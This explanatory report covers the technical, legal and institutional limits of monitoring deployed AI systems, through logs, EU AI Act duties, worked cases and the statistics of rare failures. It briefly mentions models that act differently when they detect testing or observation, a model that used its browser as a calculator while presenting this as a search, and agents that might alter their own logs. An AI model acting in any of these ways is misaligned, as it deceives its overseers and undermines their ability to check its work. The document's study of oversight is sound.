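# Limits on monitoring AI systems in use: technical, legal and institutional

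## What it means to monitor an AI system in use

Monitoring an AI system in use means measuring how it behaves and how it affects people after an organisation has deployed it. Software companies were monitoring their live services for crashes, slow responses and break-ins long before modern AI. AI systems are harder to monitor because they can fail while appearing to run normally. A chatbot that gives a fluent but wrong answer produces no error message, and the reader often has no way to tell that it is wrong.

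A deployed AI system is a model together with the software, tools and people around it, in at least partial real use, such as a hiring tool that one department is trying out on real applicants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any measurement after deployment, whether continuous or occasional. The term covers only the system and whatever interacts with it directly, so it excludes a survey of how many firms have adopted AI.

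Much of the data used in monitoring comes from logs, which are stored records of events in a system, such as inputs, outputs, errors and times. A trace links log entries so that someone can follow one task through all its steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds information about what happened to people afterwards, which logs rarely contain. Running a service generates usage data automatically, but someone has to seek out information about impacts.

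Three other activities are easy to confuse with monitoring. Testing before release measures a system before the public uses it, usually on inputs the tester chose. Incident reporting describes an event in which a system caused harm (some definitions include near misses). The third activity is incident tracking by public databases and regulators. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes companies' monitoring of their own systems from this tracking, which covers the whole industry and draws on media reports and public disclosures.

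An audit examines a system or organisation against a stated standard and reports the findings. The choice of standard can determine the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US justice system. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Both claims could be correct because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

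Not everyone distinguishes auditing from monitoring in the same way. Vadlamani and his co-authors use "auditing" for the continuous checking of live systems, which fits NIST's definition of monitoring. A participant in NIST's workshops asked how the two differed.

### Why testing before release cannot replace it

A language model usually draws its answer from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This chance grows quickly with *n*. If every query carries a one-in-100,000 risk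 of failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing a failure, while a service that answers a million queries would produce ten on average. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries and that deployed models handle billions a day.

They also offer a partial remedy, which is to extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and real users and settings often differ from those in the test.

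The city of Amsterdam found bias when it tested its welfare department's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, and revised the algorithm. Some biases remained in a real-world pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The pilot also led officials to conclude that the system was still not effective, the Pulitzer Center reports.

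The results of using an AI system also depend on the people who use it, even when the software performs exactly as it did in the test. They therefore can't be predicted from the system's test score alone. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food-assistance rules. Some caseworkers saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had fixed in advance. Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate answered about 76% correctly, well below the chatbot's own accuracy, because they did not always follow correct suggestions. Incorrect suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers otherwise found easiest.

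The best evidence in favour of testing before release comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They then measured how often the replies contained misbehaviour and compared this with the rate after release. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the company's usual tests on difficult prompts (in the categories where both were available). The simulated conversations were also harder to distinguish from real use. An AI detector classed at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated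 ones. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Even so, the forecast was far too low in one category. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, one model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which better engineering may remove. They also found that misbehaviour rates often changed more over one model's life than from one model to the next, although that comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI changed the system's instructions over the same time.

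The method needs logs from an earlier deployment to make a forecast and logs from the new one to check it. Better testing of this kind therefore increases the need for monitoring. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that only developers hold the private data that gives the strongest results.

### A council's benefits assistant

An invented case helps show who would have to notice a failure. A council hires a vendor to build a chat assistant that helps residents find out what they can claim. The vendor builds it on another company's language model and runs it on a cloud provider's computers. Under the council's rules, a household with savings below £16,000 can get help with its local tax. The assistant usually gives the right answer, but in about one conversation in 400 it tells an eligible resident that their savings will probably rule them out. Some of those residents close the page and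 never apply.

Before launch, the vendor tested the assistant on 300 realistic questions. The assistant wrongly discourages an eligible resident in one of every 400 conversations, so a test of that size had a 47% chance of finding no such error. At 40,000 conversations a year, the assistant gives about 100 eligible residents the wrong answer.

A similar error occurred in a real test, reported in Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, which covered 44 models in August and September 2025. Propel asked each model whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The older GPT-3.5 replied that the savings might make the person ineligible, although 37 states and Washington, DC, apply no savings limit to most applicants. Newer models such as GPT-5 explained this correctly. A change of model can therefore fix an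 error before anyone notices it, but it can also introduce new errors that existing tests don't cover.

A developer (called a "provider" in EU law) is an organisation that builds the model or the system. For the council's assistant, both the model company and the vendor are developers. The cloud company, whose computers run the system, is the host. The council, which puts the system into use, is the deployer. The user is whoever types the question. An affected person is anyone the output bears on, whether or not they use the system. If a woman asks a question on her father's behalf, she is the user and he is the affected person.

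Regulators, auditors and researchers have less direct access. A researcher may be limited to outside testing, studying the assistant by using it, without the developer's help. An auditor may get inside access to logs, model internals, documents or staff that are not open to the public. A regulator may have compelled access, which a law or a court can force a company to give.

Correcting the error requires five steps: recording, keeping, analysing, disclosing and acting. The software must record the conversation, and preferably which version of the model answered. Someone must keep the record long enough for a later complaint to be checked. If the vendor deletes conversations after 30 days, a resident who complains in spring about an answer from the autumn has no record to point to. An analyst must check the answer against the council's savings rule and the household's circumstances. Reading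 the conversation is not enough, because the wrong answer is polite and well written, and the resident may have thanked the assistant for it. If the vendor finds the pattern, it must disclose it to the council. One participant in NIST's workshops asked of monitoring in general, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Here the council must act, by getting the assistant corrected and by looking for the residents the assistant turned away, whose names the council may never have had.

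Contracts and settings determine what each party sees. The table shows the case where the vendor stores conversations, the model company keeps its own copy for a short time, and the host does not read its customers' data.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model company (developer) | Text going into and out of its model, while it keeps a copy | Whether an answer fits the household's case; whether the resident applied |
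| Vendor (developer) | Whole conversations, errors, the council documents behind an answer | The model's internals; residents' full circumstances; later applications |
| Cloud company (host) | Computing load, outages, volume of stored data | What the conversations contain |
| Council (deployer) | Applications, complaints, the vendor's summary figures | Conversations, unless the contract provides them; eligible people who never applied |
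| User | Their own conversation | That the answer is wrong; that others received it too |
| Affected person who is not the user | That they have no benefit | Often, that an AI system played any part |
| Regulator | Documents that the companies and the council file; whatever it can compel | Everyday behaviour; problems it does not know to ask about |
| Auditor | Records and staff within the agreed scope | Anything outside the scope; changes after the audit |
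| Researcher | Answers to their own test questions | Residents' real questions; how often the error occurs |

Estimating how many eligible residents gave up would require combining the vendor's record of wrong answers with the council's record of applications. The number could only be an estimate, because people who never apply leave no application to count. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a similar division for AI systems generally, in which company teams have the deepest technical access, while researchers and users often find behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track the product's stability and adopting organisations to check its safety in use, and warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

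Regulators have a narrow view of AI systems in use partly because of how the law is designed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act makes monitoring after release a condition of compliance for high-risk systems, but that duty falls on the provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, and that the periodic updates required afterwards may not let regulators effectively monitor agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

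### What NIST learned from practitioners

In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that set out to map this field and its difficulties. Seven of its eight authors worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* now lists the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April and May 2025, the centre held three online workshops, one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 invited experts from outside government and one for 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. The report puts the number of outside experts at about 200, and its appendix gives a total of over 250, although the three head counts add up to 216. The team also reviewed 87 papers that either described real cases of monitoring or advanced methods for it. Two reviewers sorted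 the workshop notes by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether the outputs are clear and of high quality;
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse;
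- compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects, including whether it promotes "human flourishing".

The council's assistant could pass every operational and security check while discouraging eligible claimants, so a vendor that reports only on uptime and attacks would report no problems to the council. The assistant's wrong answer is a functionality failure, the resident's decision to give up belongs under human factors, and a fall in the number of households claiming would be a large-scale impact. Rao and colleagues accept that their categories overlap.

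Overall, they find that practitioners agree on the need for monitoring, but that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. Workshop participants said that they lacked standards to measure their monitoring against, and that it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and they disagreed or were unsure about how often to check. The council therefore has no settled rule for how many conversations to sample, or for what rate of wrongful discouragement should force a correction.

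The evidence supports that finding better than it supports any ranking of the obstacles. Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views and published examples, but did not measure how often each obstacle causes problems. A participant's complaint about logs scattered across many machines might apply to most deployments or only a few. The team did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest could mean the subject is underexplored. That seems plausible, but the shares also depend on who attended and which papers the team picked.

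More than 400 people participated in a later NIST workshop on AI incidents, in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also described limits in monitoring and collecting evidence, and discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents. This suggests that the problems persisted after the 2025 workshops, but the evidence is again testimony from practitioners and doesn't include a count of affected systems.

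## What logs record and what they leave out

The council's assistant only answers questions, so its logs contain mostly the messages between it and its users. An AI agent also looks things up and acts through other software, so one request can leave entries in several companies' logs.

In another invented case, a hotel chain in the EU has 400 applications for a night manager job, and a recruiter asks an agent to choose ten applicants and invite them to interview. The chain rents the agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. A third company runs the recruitment database that holds the applications, and the invitations go out through an email provider. One applicant with eleven years' experience hears nothing and asks why.

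### One request, entry by entry

| Step | Entry it can leave | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The recruiter's words, her account, the time, the vendor's standing instructions to the model | Vendor; the model company has the text it received |
| Retrieved documents | The search query, and the CVs and hiring rules it returned | Vendor; the database company logs which files the agent opened |
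| Model call | The model requested, the model that answered, the amount of text in and out | Vendor and model company |
| Tool calls | Each tool's name, what the agent sent it, what came back, whether a rule allowed the call | Vendor; the database company and email provider log their own side |
| Output | The shortlist and any reasons the model wrote | Vendor; the model company while it keeps a copy; the hotel chain if the recruiter saves it |
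| Human decision | Who approved the list, when, and what she changed | Hotel chain, or the vendor if she approves it inside the agent |

These entries exist only if the vendor set up its logging to record them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common format for recording model calls, is marked "Development". OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, says the format includes the text of prompts and responses only if the developer opts in. A vendor that never opted in could show that the model read 6,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote 200, but could not show the text itself.

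A log can also fail to show which version of a retrieved document the agent read. In OpenTelemetry's example, the entry for a retrieved document consists of an ID and a relevance score. If the applicant later uploads a new CV under the same ID, the entry points to a file the agent never read. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends logging hashes of important inputs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An investigator can then use the hash to check whether a stored CV is the one the agent read. The log doesn't need to contain the CV, but someone must keep a copy, because the CV can't be recovered from its hash.

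*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides automated screening into four steps: extracting facts from the CV, converting them into numbers, scoring them against the job and ranking the applicants. A person then decides. A large language model can do several of these steps in a single call, and the log may then omit the intermediate results. If the model misread an applicant's dates of employment because of an unusual page layout, its log might show only a low score, whereas an older pipeline might have stored the wrong dates as a separate entry.

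Developers can ask the model to write out its reasoning and log that too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. These records would help the applicant, although a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

Logs can easily leave out the human decision. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), a dashboard that records prompts and tool names can still fail an audit if it omits approvals or the identity of whoever made the decision. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about employers who offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, defined triggers for intervention, and a record of what happened when the system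 went wrong. A good log could show that the recruiter approved ten names four seconds after the list appeared, but not whether she had ever looked at the other 390 applications.

### Where the record breaks

Log entries form a trace only if each program passes identifiers to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the fields for agents that call each other. A workflow ID stays the same for the whole task, a span ID marks one step, and a parent span ID marks the step that called it. Suppose the recruiter's request starts span 1. The agent asks a sub-agent to read the CVs (span 2, parent 1), and the sub-agent queries the database (span 3, parent 2). The parent IDs then link the database query back to the recruiter's request.

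The chain ends at the first company that doesn't store the ID. The database company's log might then show only that the vendor's software opened 400 files at 10:02, perhaps among requests it was making for dozens of other employers. The link can break even within one monitoring product. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, tells its customers that every span in a conversation must carry the same conversation ID. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that logs meant to help reconstruct events across organisations while protecting privacy still need further specification.

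A model can also change while its name stays the same, because developers often offer a general name that points to their latest version. OpenTelemetry's format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, which helps if the model company reports an exact version in the second. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, list updates to a third-party model among the events that could make applicants' scores inconsistent. They add that the vendor may struggle to investigate such an update, because under the AI Act the model company has to give the vendor only high-level documentation, and the fuller version goes only to the authorities. The vendor can also alter the shortlist without changing the model, for example by adding a standing instruction to prefer people who can start within a month.

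If an entry is missing, the vendor can run the request again, but an agent's results, like a chatbot's answers, can vary from one run to the next. Suppose the vendor reruns the request 100 times with the same model version and files, and the applicant makes the shortlist 60 times. His true chance was then probably between 50% and 70%, so the decision could easily have gone the other way. The reruns don't reveal what the agent wrote about him on the day. The vendor would also have to disconnect the email tool first, because the agent might otherwise send invitations on every run.

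When several agents work at once, parent IDs record only which agent called which, so they miss other ways that one agent can influence another. For example, if one sub-agent writes "night managers need a driving licence" in a shared file and another reads it an hour later while screening CVs, the trace doesn't link them because neither called the other. Recording which data fed into which decision would supply the link, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such entries as the most resource-intensive to record and search at scale. Communication delays also make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

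The Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the records coherent. In the hotel chain's case, that operator is the vendor. If the applicant had sent his own agent to arrange an interview time, there might have been no orchestration layer coordinating both agents, and so nobody with that responsibility.

Finally, someone may alter the log, possibly the agent itself if it can write to the files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and wants logs that agents can't tamper with. The center also names non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't later deny it.

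Cryptography can help reveal changes to a log. In the simplest design, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash: *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. Changing an old entry therefore changes its hash and every later one. A vendor that controls the whole log could still hide the change by recomputing those hashes, unless it had already given one of them to an outsider. The method also can't detect an event that the software never logged, or an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

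### What agent identifiers would fix

An agent identifier shows which agent took part in an interaction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed using identifiers to link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer, with further information in an attached "agent card". *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, just as each Boeing 747 has its own registration number.

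When many customers rent the same agent from a vendor, the database company would need an ID more specific than the product's to identify which employer's agent opened the 400 files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends persistent IDs that distinguish between otherwise identical agents and sub-agents.

Today, when one program acts on an account in another, it often presents an OAuth token, a digital pass that limits what it may do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such a token can't link an agent's activity across different counterparties, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. A shared agent ID could do both. If the vendor, the database company and the email provider all stored the same ID, an investigator could quickly match their log entries instead of guessing from timestamps. The database company could also block a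 single faulty agent without cutting off the vendor's other customers.

But the scheme depends on other companies asking for the ID. A service that deals only with agents could refuse any agent without one, but a website that also serves people and ordinary software would find that harder, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges. The paper also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Even without an attack, IDs can weaken privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that an ID that reveals nothing about the user can still help identify them when someone combines it with the times and details of activity.

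An ID also does not add to what the log records. It could show that the hotel chain's agent rejected the applicant, which he probably suspected already. But if the vendor never stored the text of the model's answer, the ID would not help him learn why he was rejected.

### What even a complete log lacks

Even if every company kept every entry and all the IDs matched, the log would not contain what the recruiter meant. She might have asked for "someone reliable", and the agent might have treated gaps in employment as a sign of unreliability, which would count against people who had taken time off to care for children. The log would contain her words and the agent's choice, but an investigator would have to infer whether that choice matched what she meant.

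Authorisation is just as hard to reconstruct. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which company policy allowed it. Several of the systems it examined produced detailed traces for developers but no equivalent record for the person whose work, account or transaction the agent had changed. The rejected applicant has no such record either. Keeping more data would not necessarily help him, since he needs a short account of one decision and the vendor has a technical file about 400 people.

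*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes adding entries about the people around the system: when authority passed between person and machine, the system's intended and actual roles, where someone checked it, how they corrected mistakes, and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an artificial hiring example and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. In the hiring case, the entries would show whether the recruiter chose the ten or merely accepted them, which matters to the applicant. They would also create more records about staff, and a recruiter who knows the software times her approvals may simply wait longer before clicking.

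Logs record little of what happens after a decision. A hotel chain that uses an AI agent to screen applicants for night manager can see how well the person it hired does, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so it can't learn from its own data whether the agent turned away someone better. The log is the same whether a rejected applicant finds another job within a week or spends a year out of work.

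There is some evidence that automatic monitoring misses problems even in a company's own services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Operators have plenty of data on such services. I expect automatic monitoring to do worse on an unfair rejection, which looks like any other rejection in the log.

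As in the council's case, the hotel chain's logs don't record people who never apply, and some may not apply because they have read that software will screen the applications. To find out how many, the chain would have to compare this vacancy with earlier ones or survey people in the trade. Its logs also wouldn't show whether a recruiter had pasted CVs into a chatbot on her personal account.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

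The AI Act's main logging duties, set out in three articles, apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I).

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, here the vendor, to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, here the hotel chain, which must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

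Both retention duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor stores everything, the hotel chain may have almost nothing to keep. The database company and the model company have no duty under these two articles unless they are also providers or deployers of a high-risk system, so the Act can leave gaps where a trace crosses from one company to another. The minimum retention period is six months, so the log may lawfully be deleted before a rejected applicant complains, although he could argue that this was too short for a hiring tool.

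Article 12 is vaguer about what the log must contain. It lists three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after release, and supporting the deployer's monitoring. It specifies a minimum set of entries only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These entries are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Input data isn't required for a search that found no match. Article 12 has no such list for a hiring tool, and it doesn't settle whether the tool's log must include the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the exact model version or an ID that other companies can use. It also doesn't prescribe a file format or itself require protection against alteration.

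Engineers and lawyers have filled in the details of Article 12 of the EU AI Act differently. In its engineering guide *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute interprets the article as calling for a log of each time the system runs, versioned datasets and a unique ID for reconstructing how the developer produced the model. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, recording technical events of this kind is not enough where people and AI systems share the work. Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and one annex into 488 questions for recruitment software alone. One question is which output patterns the provider treats as signs of risk, such as the systematic rejection of applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds.

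A general rule has advantages, since the same article has to cover both medical devices and hiring agents, and a list of required fields written in 2024 would already look dated. But two vendors could both comply and still produce logs that nobody can link. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between general calls for traceability and the tamper-evident logs an organisation would need to demonstrate how it uses a model. If a future standard specified only one thing, a shared task ID would be a good candidate, because without it even more detailed logs can't be linked across companies.

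Technical standards were supposed to supply much of the missing detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites that delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities, as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. These were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' monitoring plans, and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

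Many systems will be exempt from the logging duties for longer. A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold or put into service the first unit of that type and model before that date. A vendor that sold the first unit of a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to other employers in 2029 without meeting the Article 12 requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private employers' systems have none. Neither the amended article nor the recital explaining it specifies whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. The answer could decide whether the logging duties ever apply to an agent whose model may change several times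 a year.

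## Finding rare failures in a very large number of records

Even when logs are complete, someone has to find the failures in them. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a day, and in one of every 100,000 it tells someone that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. That makes about ten dangerous answers a day, among more conversations than any team could read.

### What a random sample can show

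The simplest approach is to read a random sample. As in a test before release, the chance of finding no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the sample size. For a failure rate of one in 100,000 and a sample of 10,000, that chance is about 90%. At two minutes a conversation, one full-time reviewer would need about nine weeks to read the sample.

A sample with no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* conversations would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If reviewers find no failures in 10,000 conversations, the bound is three in 10,000, so a company handling a million conversations a day could not rule out 300 dangerous answers a day. To lower the bound to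 one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a failure, which would take one person about six years.

The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. It applies only to the period the sample came from, so a January sample with no failures gives no assurance about a model the company installed in February.

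Reviewers can find many more failures if they know where to look. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations contains a dangerous answer, and all of these are among the 2% of conversations that mention medicines. The failure rate within that group is one in 2,000, so a random sample of 10,000 from it would contain five failures on average and almost certainly at least one. But this only helps with failures that the company has already thought of. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops named the "streetlight effect", people's habit of searching where data is easy to get, as a major challenge.

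### Why most flags can be false alarms

The company can also check every conversation with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, in this case "dangerous" and "harmless". Its true-positive rate is the share of failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

Suppose the classifier flags 95% of dangerous conversations and 1% of the others. In a day with one million conversations, ten of them dangerous, it flags nine or ten of the dangerous ones and about 10,000 of the others. Its precision, the share of flags that are real failures, is therefore only about one in 1,000.

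Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the failure is. The council's benefits assistant wrongly discouraged an eligible resident in one conversation in 400. At that rate, a million conversations would contain 2,500 failures. An equally accurate classifier would flag 2,375 of them along with 9,975 harmless conversations, so about 19% of its flags would be real. Buyers therefore can't work out what share of flags will be real if a vendor gives them only the two error rates. For half of the flags about medicines to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

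The false alarms also take up staff time. At two minutes each, 10,000 flags would fill the working day of nearly 50 people, and each reviewer would see a real failure about once a week. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so the company could easily mistake a careless reviewer for a good one. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the ten dangerous answers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* predicts that this trade-off will become harder as AI systems and the monitoring around them grow.

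Providers reduce the load by checking in layers, according to the same paper. Fast classifiers screen messages as they arrive, slower ones re-examine the flagged messages, and periodic reviews of the logs look for failures that the live checks can't detect. If the medicine classifier passed its flags to a second one with the same error rates, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to about 100, and nine real cases would remain. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd phrasing misleads both, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

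### Estimating the failure rate from the flags

A company may want to know how often its system fails even if it can't find every failure. It can estimate this rate by applying a simple correction to the share of conversations that a classifier flags.

Let *q* be the share of conversations flagged, *p* the true failure rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The flags consist of real failures, *tp*, and false alarms, *f*(1 − *p*), so

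*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In the council's case, the classifier flags 1.235% of conversations. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.235%, and dividing that by 0.94 gives the correct rate of 0.25%, or one in 400.

However, the formula requires accurate error rates, which the company can only estimate. The table shows the results when the classifier's real false-positive rate is 1% but the company enters a slightly different figure.

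| False-positive rate used | Estimate when the true rate is 250 per 100,000 | Estimate when the true rate is 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 356 | 107 |
| 0.99% | 261 | 12 |
| 1.00% | 250 | 1 |
| 1.01% | 239 | −10 |
| 1.10% | 144 | −105 |

A small mistake in the false-positive rate has little effect on the estimate for the council's common error, but a mistake of a hundredth of a percentage point makes the estimate for the rare error either twelve times too high or negative, which is impossible.

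To measure the false-positive rate, the company would run the classifier on conversations that people had already confirmed as harmless. With 10,000 of them, the measured rate could fall anywhere between about 0.8% and 1.2% by chance. Reducing the margin of error to one in 100,000 would take about 380 million confirmed conversations, more than a year of the chatbot's traffic. Even if the company knew the false-positive rate exactly, it couldn't reliably estimate the number of real failures in a single day, because the number of flags varies by about 200 either way by chance and the real failures add fewer than ten.

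A better method for rare failures is for people to read the flagged records. If reviewers read all 10,000 and confirm nine or ten failures, the company can estimate the total by dividing that number by the true-positive rate. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. The classifier is still very useful, because a random sample of 10,000 records would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing any failures.

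The true-positive rate is then the weak point. If the company tested the classifier on 20 known failures and it caught 19, its real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%, which would change the estimate by only about a quarter. The more serious problem is that somebody had already found all 20 of those failures. If the chatbot also gives dangerous answers of a kind nobody has noticed, the classifier may catch almost none of them, and the company would not learn this from the test.

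### When the right answer is missing or changes

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which conversations failed. The correct answers used for checking, known as ground truth, are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. Whether a combination of medicines is dangerous can depend on the dose and on the user's other illnesses, which the conversation may not mention. If the user falls ill a week later, the hospital may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

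Cases with a known outcome are unlikely to be typical. A council might learn that its assistant was wrong when a resident wins an appeal, but residents who believed the assistant have no reason to appeal. A classifier tested against appeals could therefore appear very accurate while missing most of the residents the assistant misled.

Acting on an alert can remove the evidence that it was right. Suppose the company's pharmacist phones a user after an alert and the user throws the tablets away. Because no harm follows, an analyst who later compares alerts with hospital admissions would count this alert as a false alarm. A participant in NIST's workshops asked a related question about how a closer link between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift.

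Drift means that the system's inputs, or the right answers to them, change over time. In winter the chatbot may get more questions about cold remedies. Software can detect this by comparing recent questions with older ones, without needing the right answers. But if regulators issue a new warning about a common painkiller, some of the old answers become dangerous even though the questions look the same. To detect that, someone has to check recent answers against current medical advice.

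The classifier's error rates can drift too. If the company launches in a new country and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the classifier will flag about 12,000 conversations per million. The correction formula, still using 1%, would give a failure rate of more than 200 per 100,000, although the true rate is still one per 100,000. Users may also change their habits, for example by learning which words trigger a warning and leaving them out. The company therefore has to keep measuring the error rates on newly labelled conversations.

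Some models also seem to behave differently when they detect observation, so a low failure rate in monitored conversations may not hold in others.

### What monitors miss in practice

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, including Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI, and an equal number from other cloud services, from Microsoft's internal incident database for June 2020 to February 2024.

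The monitors' true miss rate could be higher or lower than 38.3%. It could be higher because the database contains only detected incidents, which leaves out failures that neither people nor monitors noticed. It could be lower because a monitor might have raised some of the same alarms a few minutes after a person did.

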